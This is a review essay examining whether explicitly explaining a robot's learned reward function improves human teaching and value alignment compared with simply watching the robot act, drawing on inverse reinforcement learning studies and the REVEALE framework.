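# Whether explaining an agent's learned reward to people improves value alignment beyond letting them watch it act

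## The question and the terms it needs

Value alignment is the problem of getting an autonomous agent to pursue what the people it works for actually want. In one family of methods, a person demonstrates the task, corrects the agent or chooses between options, and the agent infers the goal from this. The inference can be wrong. The person may notice the error by watching the agent act, or the agent can report what it has learned, in words, numbers or pictures. Whether such a report improves alignment more than watching alone is an empirical question. Most of the relevant experiments come from human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together.

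### Rewards, features and what a robot can fail to learn

A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk with a laptop in the way. The person who taught the robot this task wants it to keep the cup away from the laptop, but the robot has not learned this and carries the coffee over the keyboard.

Engineers usually describe a goal of this sort with a reward function, a rule that scores states or courses of action and that the agent tries to maximise. The simplest kind adds up features. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the length of a path or the distance to a laptop, and its weight says how much it counts in the total:

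R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Suppose f₁ is the length of the path in metres and f₂ is 1 if the cup passes over the laptop and 0 otherwise. The person's intended weights are −1 and −5. A straight 2-metre path over the laptop then scores −7 and a 3-metre detour around it scores −3, so the detour is better. The robot's learned reward, its current estimate of the reward function the person has in mind, has weights of −1 for length and 0 for the laptop. Under those weights the straight path scores −2 and the detour still scores −3, so the robot goes straight. The robot plans correctly but uses the wrong weight for the laptop.

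The robot derives a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, from its reward. A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a trajectory that one party shows to teach the other, and a rollout is a trajectory that the robot carries out under its learned reward while a person watches.

The robot learned its weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. For each candidate set of weights, it computes how likely a person with those weights would be to act as the teacher did, and it shifts probability towards the candidates that make the teacher's choices likely. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions, which the literature calls the robot's belief. If the teacher gave every demonstration on an empty desk, f₂ was 0 throughout, and laptop weights of −5 and 0 fit those demonstrations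 equally well. The laptop is then an underspecified feature, meaning that the demonstrations don't determine its weight, so the robot keeps whatever it assumed about that weight at the start.

A robot with no laptop feature at all is worse off. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) warns that if a robot's representation of what people care about is insufficient, the reward it learns from it will capture the wrong objective. More demonstrations can't properly fix this, because the robot has no laptop weight to adjust.

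### The teaching loop

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe this kind of teaching as a loop in which a person and an agent work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person acts, the agent updates its estimate of the reward and acts, and the person decides what to show next. Ideally the person picks whatever teaches the agent most, which depends on the agent's current estimate. A teacher who knows that the agent's laptop weight is zero will put a laptop on the desk and demonstrate the detour, but one who doesn't know may give ten more demonstrations on the empty desk, none of which help correct that weight.

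Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this setting in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. The robot has to infer the reward function from the human's actions, and the human has a reason to act informatively because the robot can help more when it knows more about the reward. The researchers showed how to find an optimal pair of strategies if both players are rational and can coordinate perfectly before the game begins.

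People do neither reliably. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, therefore put a more realistic human into the game, one who chooses good actions more often than bad ones but makes mistakes. Leaving out the robot's own move, the rule for the human's choice is

P(a | s, b; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a; θ))

where θ is the true objective, s the state of the world, b the robot's belief and a the human's action. Q is the best result the team can expect after that action, and β measures how reliably the human picks the best option. The robot then updates its belief by Bayes' rule, b′(θ) ∝ P(a | s, b; θ) · b(θ). The human in this model is pedagogic, since each choice takes into account what the robot will learn from it. The robot is pragmatic, since it interprets each action as coming from someone who knows that the robot is learning.

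The human's choice rule depends on b, the robot's belief, so a person can follow the rule only if she knows what the robot believes. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that she cannot observe this belief directly. They assume that she can compute it or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors as part of the noise in her choices.

They tested the model on a simulated kitchen in which a robot helps to cook a meal without knowing the recipe. With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard inverse reinforcement learning, where the human ignores the robot's inferences. At β = 1, which represents a very erratic human, the success rates were 29% and 24% respectively. These figures come from solving the game by computer, with no human participants. The comparison also changes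 both players at once. In a smaller example with two recipes, the human takes the same actions under either method, and the whole gain comes from the robot interpreting her pause as a hint. The results support the idea that mutual modelling helps. The model does not cover how well a real person can work out b from watching, or whether a report of b would serve her better.

Sanneman and Shah start from that gap. They argue that people with ordinary cognitive limits may find it difficult or intractable to track an agent's beliefs over a whole interaction, and that the agent could do part of this work by giving feedback about its current understanding.

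### Two channels from agent to person

An explicit reward explanation uses words, numbers or graphics to describe the content of the learned reward, such as its features, its weights or the parts the agent is unsure of. Implicit feedback is what a person can infer about the learned reward by watching the agent act. This distinction follows *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, by Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, which sorts methods by whether the communication is intended or is a side effect of the teaching procedure.

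Implicit feedback includes more than watching the robot move. A person who pushes a robot arm towards the table and feels it push back can infer that the robot has learned the task incorrectly. A robot that has its teacher choose between two trajectories, one ending at the table and one away from it, reveals that it has not learned where the object belongs. Habibian and colleagues also point out that implicit feedback and explanation can be combined. In practice, a person who receives an explanation nearly always sees the robot move as well, so the relevant comparison is between watching with an explanation and watching without one.

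The terms "explicit" and "implicit" have different meanings across the literature. "Implicit feedback" often refers to information passing from person to machine, the opposite of the direction studied here. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) list "implicit human feedback" among the underexplored topics of their survey, meaning signals from people that developers could use to align a model. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) uses "explicit" and "implicit" to distinguish whether a human or robot can write down its reward function or can only answer questions that reflect it.

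Explaining a reward and showing behaviour also overlap when an agent selects demonstrations to inform people, as when a self-driving car picks the videos that best convey how aggressively it has learned to drive. Habibian and colleagues class such demonstrations as an explicit method. Sanneman and Shah likewise count trajectories as a form of reward explanation. They divide explanations into "feature space" techniques, which present features and weights, and "policy space" techniques, which present actions. An experiment that tests a list of weights against hand-picked demonstrations therefore compares two kinds of explanation. Many experiments leave out the condition in which people watch the robot do its ordinary work and nobody chooses what they see.

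### Where the question comes from

In a 2021 paper, Sanneman and Shah proposed an experiment to compare a broad range of reward explanations across several tasks. They knew of no study that had done this. The tasks would range from a simple grid world to route planning, which participants would do while monitoring a second robot. They expected lists of features and weights to work best where the reward and the environment are simple, and trajectories to work best where they are complex. Every condition in the plan gives people some explanation. The condition closest to watching shows them the best and worst trajectories under the robot's reward, but an ordinary observer would not see the worst one.

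They made the comparison in later experiments, and in March 2023 Sanneman and Shah (2023) named the wider programme in *Transparent Value Alignment*. Sanneman's MIT doctoral thesis of the same title (Sanneman, 2023) defines it as a two-way process of communication and inference, in which the agent infers the person's goals and explanations show the person how the inference is going. In the abstract, Sanneman writes that "direct and explicit feedback" about the learning process can enable people to teach robots more efficiently and effectively. This is the claim at issue, and the abstract presents it as a reason for the work. The experiments it summarises vary the explanation technique, the number of features, the number of simultaneous tasks and the number of agents, but it mentions no group that only watched. The programme therefore supplies the question's terms and much of its motivation,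 while the comparison with watching has to come largely from experiments that other people designed for other purposes.

### Three expectations

One can hold quite different views about how that comparison will turn out, and each has a serious case behind it.

The argument for explaining a learned reward is that behaviour can hide its errors. A rollout shows only what the reward recommends in the situations that happen to arise. The robot with the wrong reward weight for laptops moves correctly over an empty desk, but a statement of its weights exposes the error before any laptop is at risk. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* claims that its method likewise reveals wrong reward estimates in situations that the data do not contain.

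Behaviour can also conceal how sure the robot is. Take one robot that is certain the laptop weight is −0.5, and another that gives a 90% probability to 0 and a 10% probability to −5. The second robot's average is also −0.5. With a reward that is linear in its weights, a robot that simply maximises expected reward acts on the averages alone, so the two robots behave identically on every desk. Yet one good demonstration would set the second robot right and leave the first unmoved, and a teacher would dearly like to know which of them is in the room. (Robots that ask questions, or that act in order to learn, do give some of this away.)

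Someone who expects little from explanation can argue that people care about what the robot does. *Value Alignment Verification* defines a robot as exactly aligned with a person if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function. By that definition, a difference in reward weights that never changes an action is not misalignment, so knowing about it is no use. The same paper develops a "driving test", a small number of queries that let a person verify a robot's alignment. People are also practised at inferring goals from movement, whereas a table of weights requires them to do the robot's planning in their heads. Sanneman and Shah acknowledge that even people who understand every feature and weight may be unable to turn them into a good plan, and that people may not understand them all when there are many features. But the driving test requires someone to choose the situations, which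 a person who only watches the robot's daily work cannot do. Its guarantees also assume a rational robot and a reward that is linear in features the person and robot share.

Explanation could also do harm. A rollout comes from the policy itself, but an explanation may describe something simpler. In their review, Habibian and colleagues describe methods that search for the decision tree that best matches a trained neural network's behaviour. People read the tree, but the network may do things that the tree leaves out. They also find that communication generally raises people's trust in a robot. That is welcome when the robot deserves it, but a person who trusts a wrong reward may stop checking it.

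An explanation might even change what the person wants. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people construct their preferences partly through interaction, particularly with adaptive technologies, whereas most work on alignment treats preferences as fixed targets. If the robot announces that it counts only the length of the path, and its owner then decides that the laptop hardly matters, the gap between −5 and 0 closes even though the robot has learned nothing. That change is welcome if the owner has a good reason for it, such as having just learned that the cup has a sealed lid, but not if the owner has merely deferred to a robot that sounded confident.

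How much weight each expectation deserves depends on the type of explanation, because different types can have different effects. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large experiment on people working with software agents, compared several types of explanation with no explanation. It reported benefits for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to differ for the outcome to change, but shortcomings for confidence scores.

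### What "improves alignment" can mean

McKinlay (2025) observes that definitions of value alignment in the literature are diverse and often shallow. This problem carries over to experiments on explanation, where three outcomes in particular are called "better alignment."

Reward understanding is how accurately a person knows the agent's learned reward, whether or not that reward is right. A person can therefore score perfectly on tests of it even when the reward would lead a robot to ruin a laptop. Sanneman and Shah propose four such tests. Participants describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick out the features it uses from a longer list and weight them, choose the trajectory the robot would prefer, and produce the trajectory they think is best under the robot's reward. The last test is scored as 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / R(ξ*), where ξ* is the optimal trajectory, ξᴴ is the participant's,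 and R is the robot's reward.

Reward alignment is how closely the agent's learned reward matches the reward the person intends. It can be measured directly as the distance between the learned and intended weights, but outside the laboratory the intended weights often exist only in someone's head. Sanneman proposes four metrics for such cases and finds in a factor analysis that they reflect two components: feature alignment, the similarity of features and weights, and policy alignment, the similarity of the resulting policies. Asking participants what they want and comparing their answers with the agent's weights measures reward alignment, whereas asking what they think the agent is optimizing measures reward understanding. The two are easy to confuse in an experiment that gives participants a reward to learn.

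The remaining outcome is how well the agent then acts. The usual measure is regret, the difference in intended reward between the best available trajectory and the one the agent takes. For the coffee robot that is −3 − (−7) = 4. Habibian and colleagues warn that regret and the distance between the learned and intended weights do not always change together. If the detour adds one metre, the robot changes its path when the laptop weight falls below −1. Correcting the weight from 0 to −0.9 brings it nearer to the intended −5 but leaves the regret at 4. Correcting it further to −1.1 removes the regret, although the weight is still far from −5 and the robot would make the same error again on a desk where the detour adds two metres.

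An explanation first affects the person's understanding. For it to improve the learned reward, the person must then have a chance to teach, see which demonstration or correction would help, and be able to give it. For the new reward to improve behaviour, its weights must differ from the old ones in a way that changes the robot's choices. Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeds. The reward and behaviour can also improve without better understanding, since a robot that asks better questions can learn a better reward from a person who has no idea what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues conclude from the studies they review that feedback about a robot's learning can improve people's teaching, but they count feedback through both behaviour and messages. Their conclusion supports giving people this feedback, but leaves open how much an explicit message adds once the person can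 already see the robot move.

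## Robots that choose what to show

How much an explanation of a robot's learned reward can add depends on what people could have worked out by watching. People learn little about the reward from watching a robot work at an empty desk, but the robot could choose situations in which its behaviour reveals more. It would still communicate only by moving, so experiments on such robots show roughly how much people can learn by watching when the examples are well chosen.

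### Why different rewards produce the same behaviour

Suppose the coffee robot's reward is

R = −time − w × nearness

where time is in seconds and nearness is 1 if the cup passes the laptop and 0 if it keeps clear. An observer knows this formula but not the weight w, and considers 0, 1 and 3 equally likely. The short route takes 4 seconds and passes the laptop. On one desk the detour that avoids the laptop takes 6 seconds, and on another it takes 4.5.

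| w | Short route | 6-second detour | Robot's choice | 4.5-second detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | short | −4.5 | short |
| 1 | −5 | −6 | short | −4.5 | detour |
| 3 | −7 | −6 | detour | −4.5 | detour |

If the robot takes the short route on the first desk, the observer can rule out w = 3 and nothing else. A hundred more runs on the same desk wouldn't help her, because robots with weights of 0 and 1 behave identically there and differ only on the second desk. The robot takes the short route whenever w is smaller than the extra time the detour takes, so each desk shows only whether w is above or below a single threshold, which is 2 on the first desk and 0.5 on the second.

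A robot can use this by choosing the desk where people watch it. If its weight is 0, one run on the second desk is enough to identify the weight, and if its weight is 3, one run on the first desk is enough. If its weight is 1, the observer needs to see a run on each. A robot that works at whatever desk comes next may need many more runs. If one desk in ten has the shorter detour, the observer waits ten runs on average to see one.

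Stating w settles the matter at once if the listener can work out what behaviour a weight implies. If she is told that w = 1, she still has to work out that 4 + 1 is more than 4.5 before she expects the detour. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that this step is particularly hard when a feature, such as a car's aggressiveness, is hard to define. They cite a 2020 study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, which suggests that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the numerical reward.

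The ambiguity in the laptop example is a small case of a general one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave an agent's behaviour exactly as it was. If such a change turns one reward into another, no amount of that behaviour can tell the two apart, and the reward is only partially identifiable. For an agent that always acts optimally, doubling every term is a change of this kind. Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is a less obvious one:

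R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount applied to later rewards. Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be 0 wherever the task ends. In effect, the agent gains some reward on entering a state and loses it again on leaving. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, apart from −Φ(s₀) for the starting state, which is the same for every route from that start, so the routes keep their order. This ambiguity complicates explanations too, since two robots could truthfully report quite different reward functions and still always act the same way.

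Someone watching a robot learns even less about its reward in the states it doesn't visit, because an optimal agent's trajectories show its choices only in the states it does. Skalse and colleagues find that the reward in unvisited states can take almost any value, as long as the agent still does best by keeping to its usual course.

People can infer more about a robot's reward when the robot sometimes errs. Suppose it chooses each route with probability proportional to exp(R), the same kind of noisy choice that Fisac and colleagues assumed for people. On the desk with the 6-second detour, it then takes the short route 88% of the time if w = 0, 73% if w = 1 and 27% if w = 3. Someone who watched enough runs on that one desk could tell all three weights apart. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noisily rational behaviour leaves fewer rewards indistinguishable than optimal behaviour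 does. Engineers usually try to remove such errors, which also removes the information they give about the reward.

Ambiguity that never changes an action does no harm, but it can start to matter when the robot moves to a new setting. Skalse and colleagues show that learning about a reward in one environment may give essentially no information about how it ranks actions in another, if the effects of actions differ in enough states. This holds for a broad class of data that includes optimal behaviour. The result relies on rewards that can depend on where an action happens to lead, and an observer who already knows that the reward consists of time and nearness faces far less ambiguity. But the theorems also assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent chooses, and a person who watches a few runs has neither. The results suggest that data from several environments would reduce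 the ambiguity, and changing the desk provides such data.

### Choosing scenes for an imperfect observer

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, reversed the usual roles in inverse reinforcement learning by having a person infer a simulated self-driving car's reward from its driving. Cakmak and Lopes had already written an algorithm that selects the most informative demonstrations for a learner who infers exactly. Huang and colleagues doubted that people infer exactly, and modeled observers who infer only approximately.

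In every model, the observer updates a belief about the weights θ by Bayes' rule after each rollout ξ. The models differ in P(ξ | θ), which measures how well the rollout fits a candidate θ. For the exact observer, P(ξ | θ) is 1 if the rollout is the best possible trajectory under θ and 0 otherwise, so a path that differs from the best one by a few centimetres permanently rules out θ. Some approximate observers keep θ if its best trajectory lies within some distance of the rollout, while others lower its probability gradually as that distance grows. The distance can be a difference in reward, the average physical gap between the two paths, or whether the car follows the same strategy, such as merging ahead of another car instead of behind it. These options combine into five distinct models.

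The algorithm then picks scenes one at a time from 21,216 highway situations, each with three lanes and one other car. Each time, it adds the scene whose rollout most raises the probability that the modelled observer assigns to the true weights. It stops after ten scenes or when no further scene helps. For the exact observer, which reasons perfectly, it stopped after one scene because every other candidate reward would have produced at least a slightly different path there.

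Huang and colleagues recruited 191 participants online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each participant watched one set of rollouts and then saw six new scenes, each with four possible trajectories. For each scene, they had to pick the trajectory that matched the car's driving style and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. The score was the confidence rating if the answer was right and minus the rating if it was wrong.

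Rollouts chosen for a modeled observer who judges physical distance, with a fixed tolerance, produced the best scores. They beat the single rollout chosen for the exact observer model (p = 0.025), but most of the other approximate models did not do much better than the exact one. Huang and colleagues picked the distance model out of five after seeing the scores, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The number of rollouts in a set had no detectable relation to the scores.

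Another group, of whom 28 passed the check, saw eight scenes drawn at random. This is close to ordinary watching, where the car meets whatever traffic is there. People who saw the chosen rollouts scored higher than this group, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

One reason was that people tended to assume the car always did what they had seen it do. People who had seen it merge behind another vehicle but never in front did worse on a scene where it should merge in front than people who had seen neither. Huang and colleagues therefore extended the algorithm so that, once no scene added much information, it added examples of any strategy not yet shown. The new scenes did outperform the random ones (p = 0.049), although Huang and colleagues note that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Random scenes that covered every strategy did not reliably outperform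 the original random set (p = 0.159), so coverage alone doesn't seem to explain the gain.

There is therefore some evidence, but not much, that a robot can improve on ordinary watching by choosing which scenes to show. The random group is also an odd stand-in for ordinary watching, because everyone in it saw the same eight scenes. Huang and colleagues tried to make that sequence typical by generating 1,000 random sequences, ranking them by how well each would teach an exact observer, and taking the median. But they also report that their random sequence teaches such an observer perfectly, so the ranking is a poor guide to how much a person would learn from it. Sanneman and Shah point out that the method also assumes people already know which features the robot uses.

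The journal version, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (2019), proposes a stronger model of the observer and analyses what happens when the assumed model is wrong. It concludes that the original candidate models of the observer don't fully capture how people extrapolate from what they see. A robot needs such a model to choose which scenes to show. If it states its reward weights instead, it doesn't need the model to decide what to report, but its listener must be able to use the weights.

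### What the observer already expects

Observers learn most from a rollout that contradicts their expectations. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery robot for which mud carries three times the penalty of an ordinary action. In the first scene, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid some mud. The observer now knows that mud is penalized, but not how heavily, so in a second scene she may expect the robot to take four extra steps, but it goes straight through. The first scene puts a lower limit on the mud penalty and the second an upper limit, just as the two desks do for w.

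Standard methods judge how informative a rollout is by comparing it with versions in which the robot changes one action and then continues optimally. Some of these versions make no sense to a person. For example, a robot might step around one patch of mud and then walk into another, which would not be optimal under any reward in the delivery task. Lee and colleagues instead sample reward weights the observer may still consider possible and compute what a robot with each set of weights would do. They pick the rollout that rules out the largest share of the remaining weights when compared with those expected behaviors, then update the observer's presumed belief and repeat.

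An online study tested the new method with 216 people in three small games. Participants learned which features counted but had to infer the weights from five to seven rollouts per game, then produce the robot's best path in six new layouts. Half saw rollouts chosen by the new method, and half saw rollouts chosen by the standard one. On the hardest layouts, 44% of answers were correct with the new method, compared with 37% with the standard method. On the easiest layouts, 83% were correct with the new method, compared with 90%. Accuracy across all layouts did not differ significantly (p = 0.49), and people who saw the new method's rollouts reported more mental effort.

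The loss on easy layouts came mainly from participants who saw all three features at once. They got 75% right, compared with 91% for those whose rollouts covered two features at a time before covering all three. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few rollouts may have been hard to take in because they differed too much from what people expected.

In theory, every set of rollouts narrowed down the weights equally, so an ideal observer would have learned the same amount from any of them. The groups differed because of how people learn. Even with selected rollouts and a list of the features, participants solved only 40% of the hardest layouts, though the test counted any suboptimal path as wrong. It seems that stating the weights explicitly could help a lot, but the test can't distinguish participants who misjudged the weights from those who knew them and planned badly. A group that read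 the weights would have separated these two explanations, since reading them would have helped little if planning was the obstacle.

### Watching while teaching

In both of these experiments the robot's reward was fixed, and participants only had to understand it. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) let people watch the robot act on a reward that they were teaching it. The 26 participants steered a simulated robot through a grid towards one of two goals. They were to use the preferred goal if the robot could reach it within a limited number of moves, and the other goal if not. After every five demonstrations, the robot inferred a reward and derived a policy from it.

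One group then watched five rollouts of that policy, which the software sampled to roughly match the robot's overall ratio of successes to failures. The other group saw no rollouts until the experiment ended. Both groups saw a performance score, the percentage of starting squares from which the robot reached a goal. They taught until the score passed 95% or they had completed ten rounds.

Everyone who watched rollouts brought the robot to 100%. Among those who saw only the score, six people went through all ten rounds, and four of them never reached 100%. Those who watched rollouts also needed fewer demonstrations and could predict the robot better. After the first round they correctly predicted 2.3 of its five moves on average, compared with 1.5 in the other group, and at the end 4.0 compared with 3.3. But they did not rate their own understanding any higher. One of them said the rollouts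 had shown that "it's not going to learn from one side." A participant who saw only the score gave up after noticing that it had stopped changing.

This experiment is small, and a run counts as successful if it ends at any goal the participant has demonstrated, even the less preferred one. A score of 100% therefore doesn't show that the robot had learned when to choose each goal. The first version of the paper says that rollouts improve "user understanding". The abstract of the journal version, *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration* (2025), claims more narrowly that they improve people's ability to predict the robot's goals and actions, which is what the tests measured.

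Gu and colleagues describe their rollouts as explanations, but they compared watching the robot with not watching it. The gain is therefore evidence for implicit feedback, and an explicit message would have to improve on it to show a benefit of its own. Such a message would also have been awkward to write in this task. The robot's reward had a separate weight for every square of the grid, so stating it would have meant giving the teacher a map full of numbers.

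The choice of rollouts also matters when people teach robots. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019), teachers watched trajectories that the learned policy produced from different starting points. According to Gu and colleagues' summary, this improved teaching only when the trajectories showed how well the robot had generalised. Teaching did not improve significantly when the trajectories started from places the teacher had already covered, or from places the teacher chose. So letting people choose what they watch is not enough if they don't know where the robot is likely to fail.

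### How much watching a fair comparison needs

Researchers who compare an explanation with watching have to decide how much participants watch. The simplest choice is to show them one rollout in an arbitrary situation, but this represents watching poorly. In the laptop example, even a perfect reasoner who sees one run on one of the two desks can be certain of w in only one case out of three, while someone who is told the value of w is always certain. An experiment with these two groups would show a large benefit from explaining, but the entire benefit would disappear if the first group saw one run on each desk.

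A single rollout may mislead real people. Huang and colleagues' participants drew the wrong conclusion when they saw one strategy without its opposite, and a single rollout can't show both. If an experiment compares an explanation with a single rollout, the explanation could do better partly because it corrects a mistake that the experiment itself caused.

For a fair comparison, the group that only watches the robot needs to see several rollouts in situations where the robot's priorities conflict. How to choose those situations depends on the experiment's purpose. To test whether a robot in ordinary use should also explain itself, the rollouts should be a sample of its ordinary work, long enough to resemble what an owner would see. To test whether a statement conveys something that movement can't, the experiment should compare the statement with rollouts chosen as carefully as the statement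 was written. Both groups should get the same amount of time, and the group that receives the explanation should also see the same rollouts.

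## Using explanations to test a learned reward

A rollout can expose a wrong reward only if someone thinks of a situation where that reward leads to bad behaviour and then stages it. Saaduddin Mahmud, Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein tried to avoid both steps in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*. In their framework, REVEALE (reward verification and re-alignment using explanations), an agent explains its reward in situations it already knows, a person judges the explanation, and the agent learns from the judgement.

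### A dog without its owner

Their example is an autonomous car learning when to stop. In its training data, the driver always stops for a person who is crossing with dogs. Dogs usually come with people, so the data contain no dog on its own. Four reward functions fit the data equally well:

| What the reward favours stopping for | Person with dogs | Person alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
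| R₁: people | stop | stop | drive on | drive on |
| R₂: people with dogs | stop | drive on | drive on | drive on |
| R₃: people or dogs | stop | stop | stop | drive on |
| R₄: any object | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The intended reward is R₃, but the car may learn R₂ and then fail to stop for a stray dog. Watching the car encounter people with dogs can't reveal the error, because all four rewards produce the same behaviour in that situation (the partial identifiability described earlier). A rollout with a stray dog would reveal it, but staging one on a real road is risky.

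REVEALE instead has the car explain its reward for the familiar scene of a person with dogs. If the car has learned R₂, its explanation gives the feature "dog" a low weight. Someone who sees this can infer that the car may not stop for a dog without a person. She has to notice that the weight is too low, but she can do so without having thought of stray dogs beforehand.

### From explanation to new reward

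The agent starts with pairs of trajectories, which need not be optimal, and a ranking of each pair. It scores each candidate reward R by how well it fits the rankings D:

P(D | R) = ∏ exp(βR(τ₁)) / [exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))]

Here τ₁ is the better trajectory of each pair, R(τ) is the total reward along a trajectory, and β measures how reliable the rankings are. The agent combines this score with a prior and takes the most probable reward as its first guess.

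A person, called the tester by Mahmud and colleagues, then picks some states from the training data. For each state, the agent reports the reward and a feature attribution, a list of numbers measuring how much each feature influences the reward there. The experiments compare three kinds of attribution. A gradient shows how the reward changes as each feature increases. A saliency map shows the size of that change without its sign. LIME fits a simple linear model to the reward in nearby states and uses its coefficients as the attribution.

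If the tester approves the explanation, the agent stores it as correct. If she rejects it, she can supply the correct attribution herself. Mahmud and colleagues expect this to be hard in practice, so they also let her compare the rejected explanation with one from another plausible reward and choose the better one. The pseudocode in *REVEALE*, an earlier workshop version by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, also lets her give no answer.

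The agent then updates its belief with the feedback C:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) · P(D | R) · P(R)

For linear rewards, P(C | R) is zero if R conflicts with any piece of feedback, and the same constant for every other R. If the tester ranks explanation A above explanation B, the agent discards every reward whose explanation is closer to B than to A. It then takes the most probable remaining reward and repeats the tests until it passes them all. In the car example, the tester rejects the explanation for R₂ and prefers the one for R₃, which eliminates R₂ without a new demonstration. When the reward is a neural network, the agent minimises a penalty for disagreeing with the feedback instead of discarding rewards.

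### How much ambiguity the feedback removes

With a linear reward, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same in every state, so one correct gradient from the tester is enough to identify the reward. Mahmud and colleagues prove this as the ideal case, but a person who can write down the correct weights has little need for an agent to infer them.

Their result for rankings is more useful. Each ranking of two random gradient explanations removes half of the remaining rewards on average, so removing x% of them takes

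k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

rankings. Four are enough to remove 90% and seven to remove 99%. The proof requires explanations that point in random directions, and the researchers note that real ones may not. In their simulations with linear rewards, the agent needed 64 rankings to reach its best accuracy.

Saliency maps leave more ambiguity. Even a perfect one is compatible with up to 2ᵈ rewards, where d is the number of features, because it doesn't show whether each weight is positive or negative. For the coffee robot, a saliency of 5 for the laptop fits both the intended weight of −5 and a weight of +5, which would make the robot seek out the laptop.

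### Results in five simulated domains

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated domains, each with a gap or a misleading pattern in the training data. DogWalk is the car example. In LavaLand, the training data contain no lava. In WaterWorld, the water is always in the same places, so the agent can't tell whether to avoid water or those places. In AVNav, a route-planning task, roads with good mobile reception also tend to have bad accident records. In CoinRush, coins and enemies have fixed colours during training but not in the test.

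The baseline agent learned from ranked trajectories alone. The other agents also received rankings of explanations, 64 in the three domains with linear rewards and 256 in AVNav and CoinRush, where the reward is a neural network. The table gives each agent's average true reward in new test environments, over 60 random seeds.

| Domain | No explanations | Gradient | Saliency map | LIME | Agent given the true reward |
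|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

Gradient explanations brought the agent to or near the best possible score in every domain except AVNav, where they closed about two thirds of the gap. The worst AVNav run improved even more, from −24.0 to −4.7. A good average score can still include dangerous mistakes, so the researchers also counted how often agents avoided risky states. Agents with gradient or LIME explanations avoided water and lava, but in DogWalk they still encountered risks 11% of the time.

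In DogWalk, the agent earned much less reward with feedback on saliency maps than with no explanation, contrary to the paper's claim that any of the explanations improves on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The agent learned that dogs matter but not whether to avoid them. It earned −15.6 with exact feedback from the tester, the same as with rankings, so the problem is the explanation rather than the answers.

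The baseline received no feedback equivalent to those 64 or 256 answers. Mahmud and colleagues tested whether more ranked trajectories would help, and found no gain beyond 128 with linear rewards or 1,024 with neural networks. But the extra trajectories came from the same source as the originals and had the same gaps. A closer comparison would have been an agent whose tester ranked rollouts in new scenes. The researchers mention deploying the agent and collecting data on its mistakes, which is close to learning by watching, but they set it aside because it can be unsafe, costly and slow. Their results therefore show that feedback on explanations can repair a reward, but not that it does so better than feedback on behaviour.

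### What the tester has to get right

These simulations had no human participants. Mahmud and colleagues assume a tester who can reason about what makes a state good or bad and who gives accurate feedback. Their analysis of linear rewards also assumes that every ranking is correct and that the tester measures the similarity of two explanations the same way the agent does.

The shared measure is a demanding assumption. Suppose the coffee robot's owner wants weights of −1 for path length and −5 for the laptop, and the robot offers her two explanations, one with weights of −1 and −2 and the other with −6 and −30. The first pair looks closer to what she wants, so she may well choose it. But the second pair is her own weights multiplied by six, which changes no decision, so a robot with those weights would do exactly what she wants. A robot with −1 and −2 would move over the laptop whenever going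 around it added more than two metres.

The analysis uses cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between weights and ignores their overall size, so it ranks −6 and −30 first. If the owner chooses −1 and −2, the update assigns her intended reward a probability of zero, and no later answer can raise it. Scaling both explanations to the same total before showing them would prevent this error.

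A careless approval does similar damage. With linear rewards, the algorithm treats an approved explanation as exactly right, so an owner who accepts −1 and −3 because both signs look correct permanently fixes the ratio between them. With neural-network rewards, a wrong answer adds a penalty but doesn't exclude any possible reward. A version of REVEALE for real people would probably need to tolerate mistakes with linear rewards too.

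### Pairs of trajectories with their rewards

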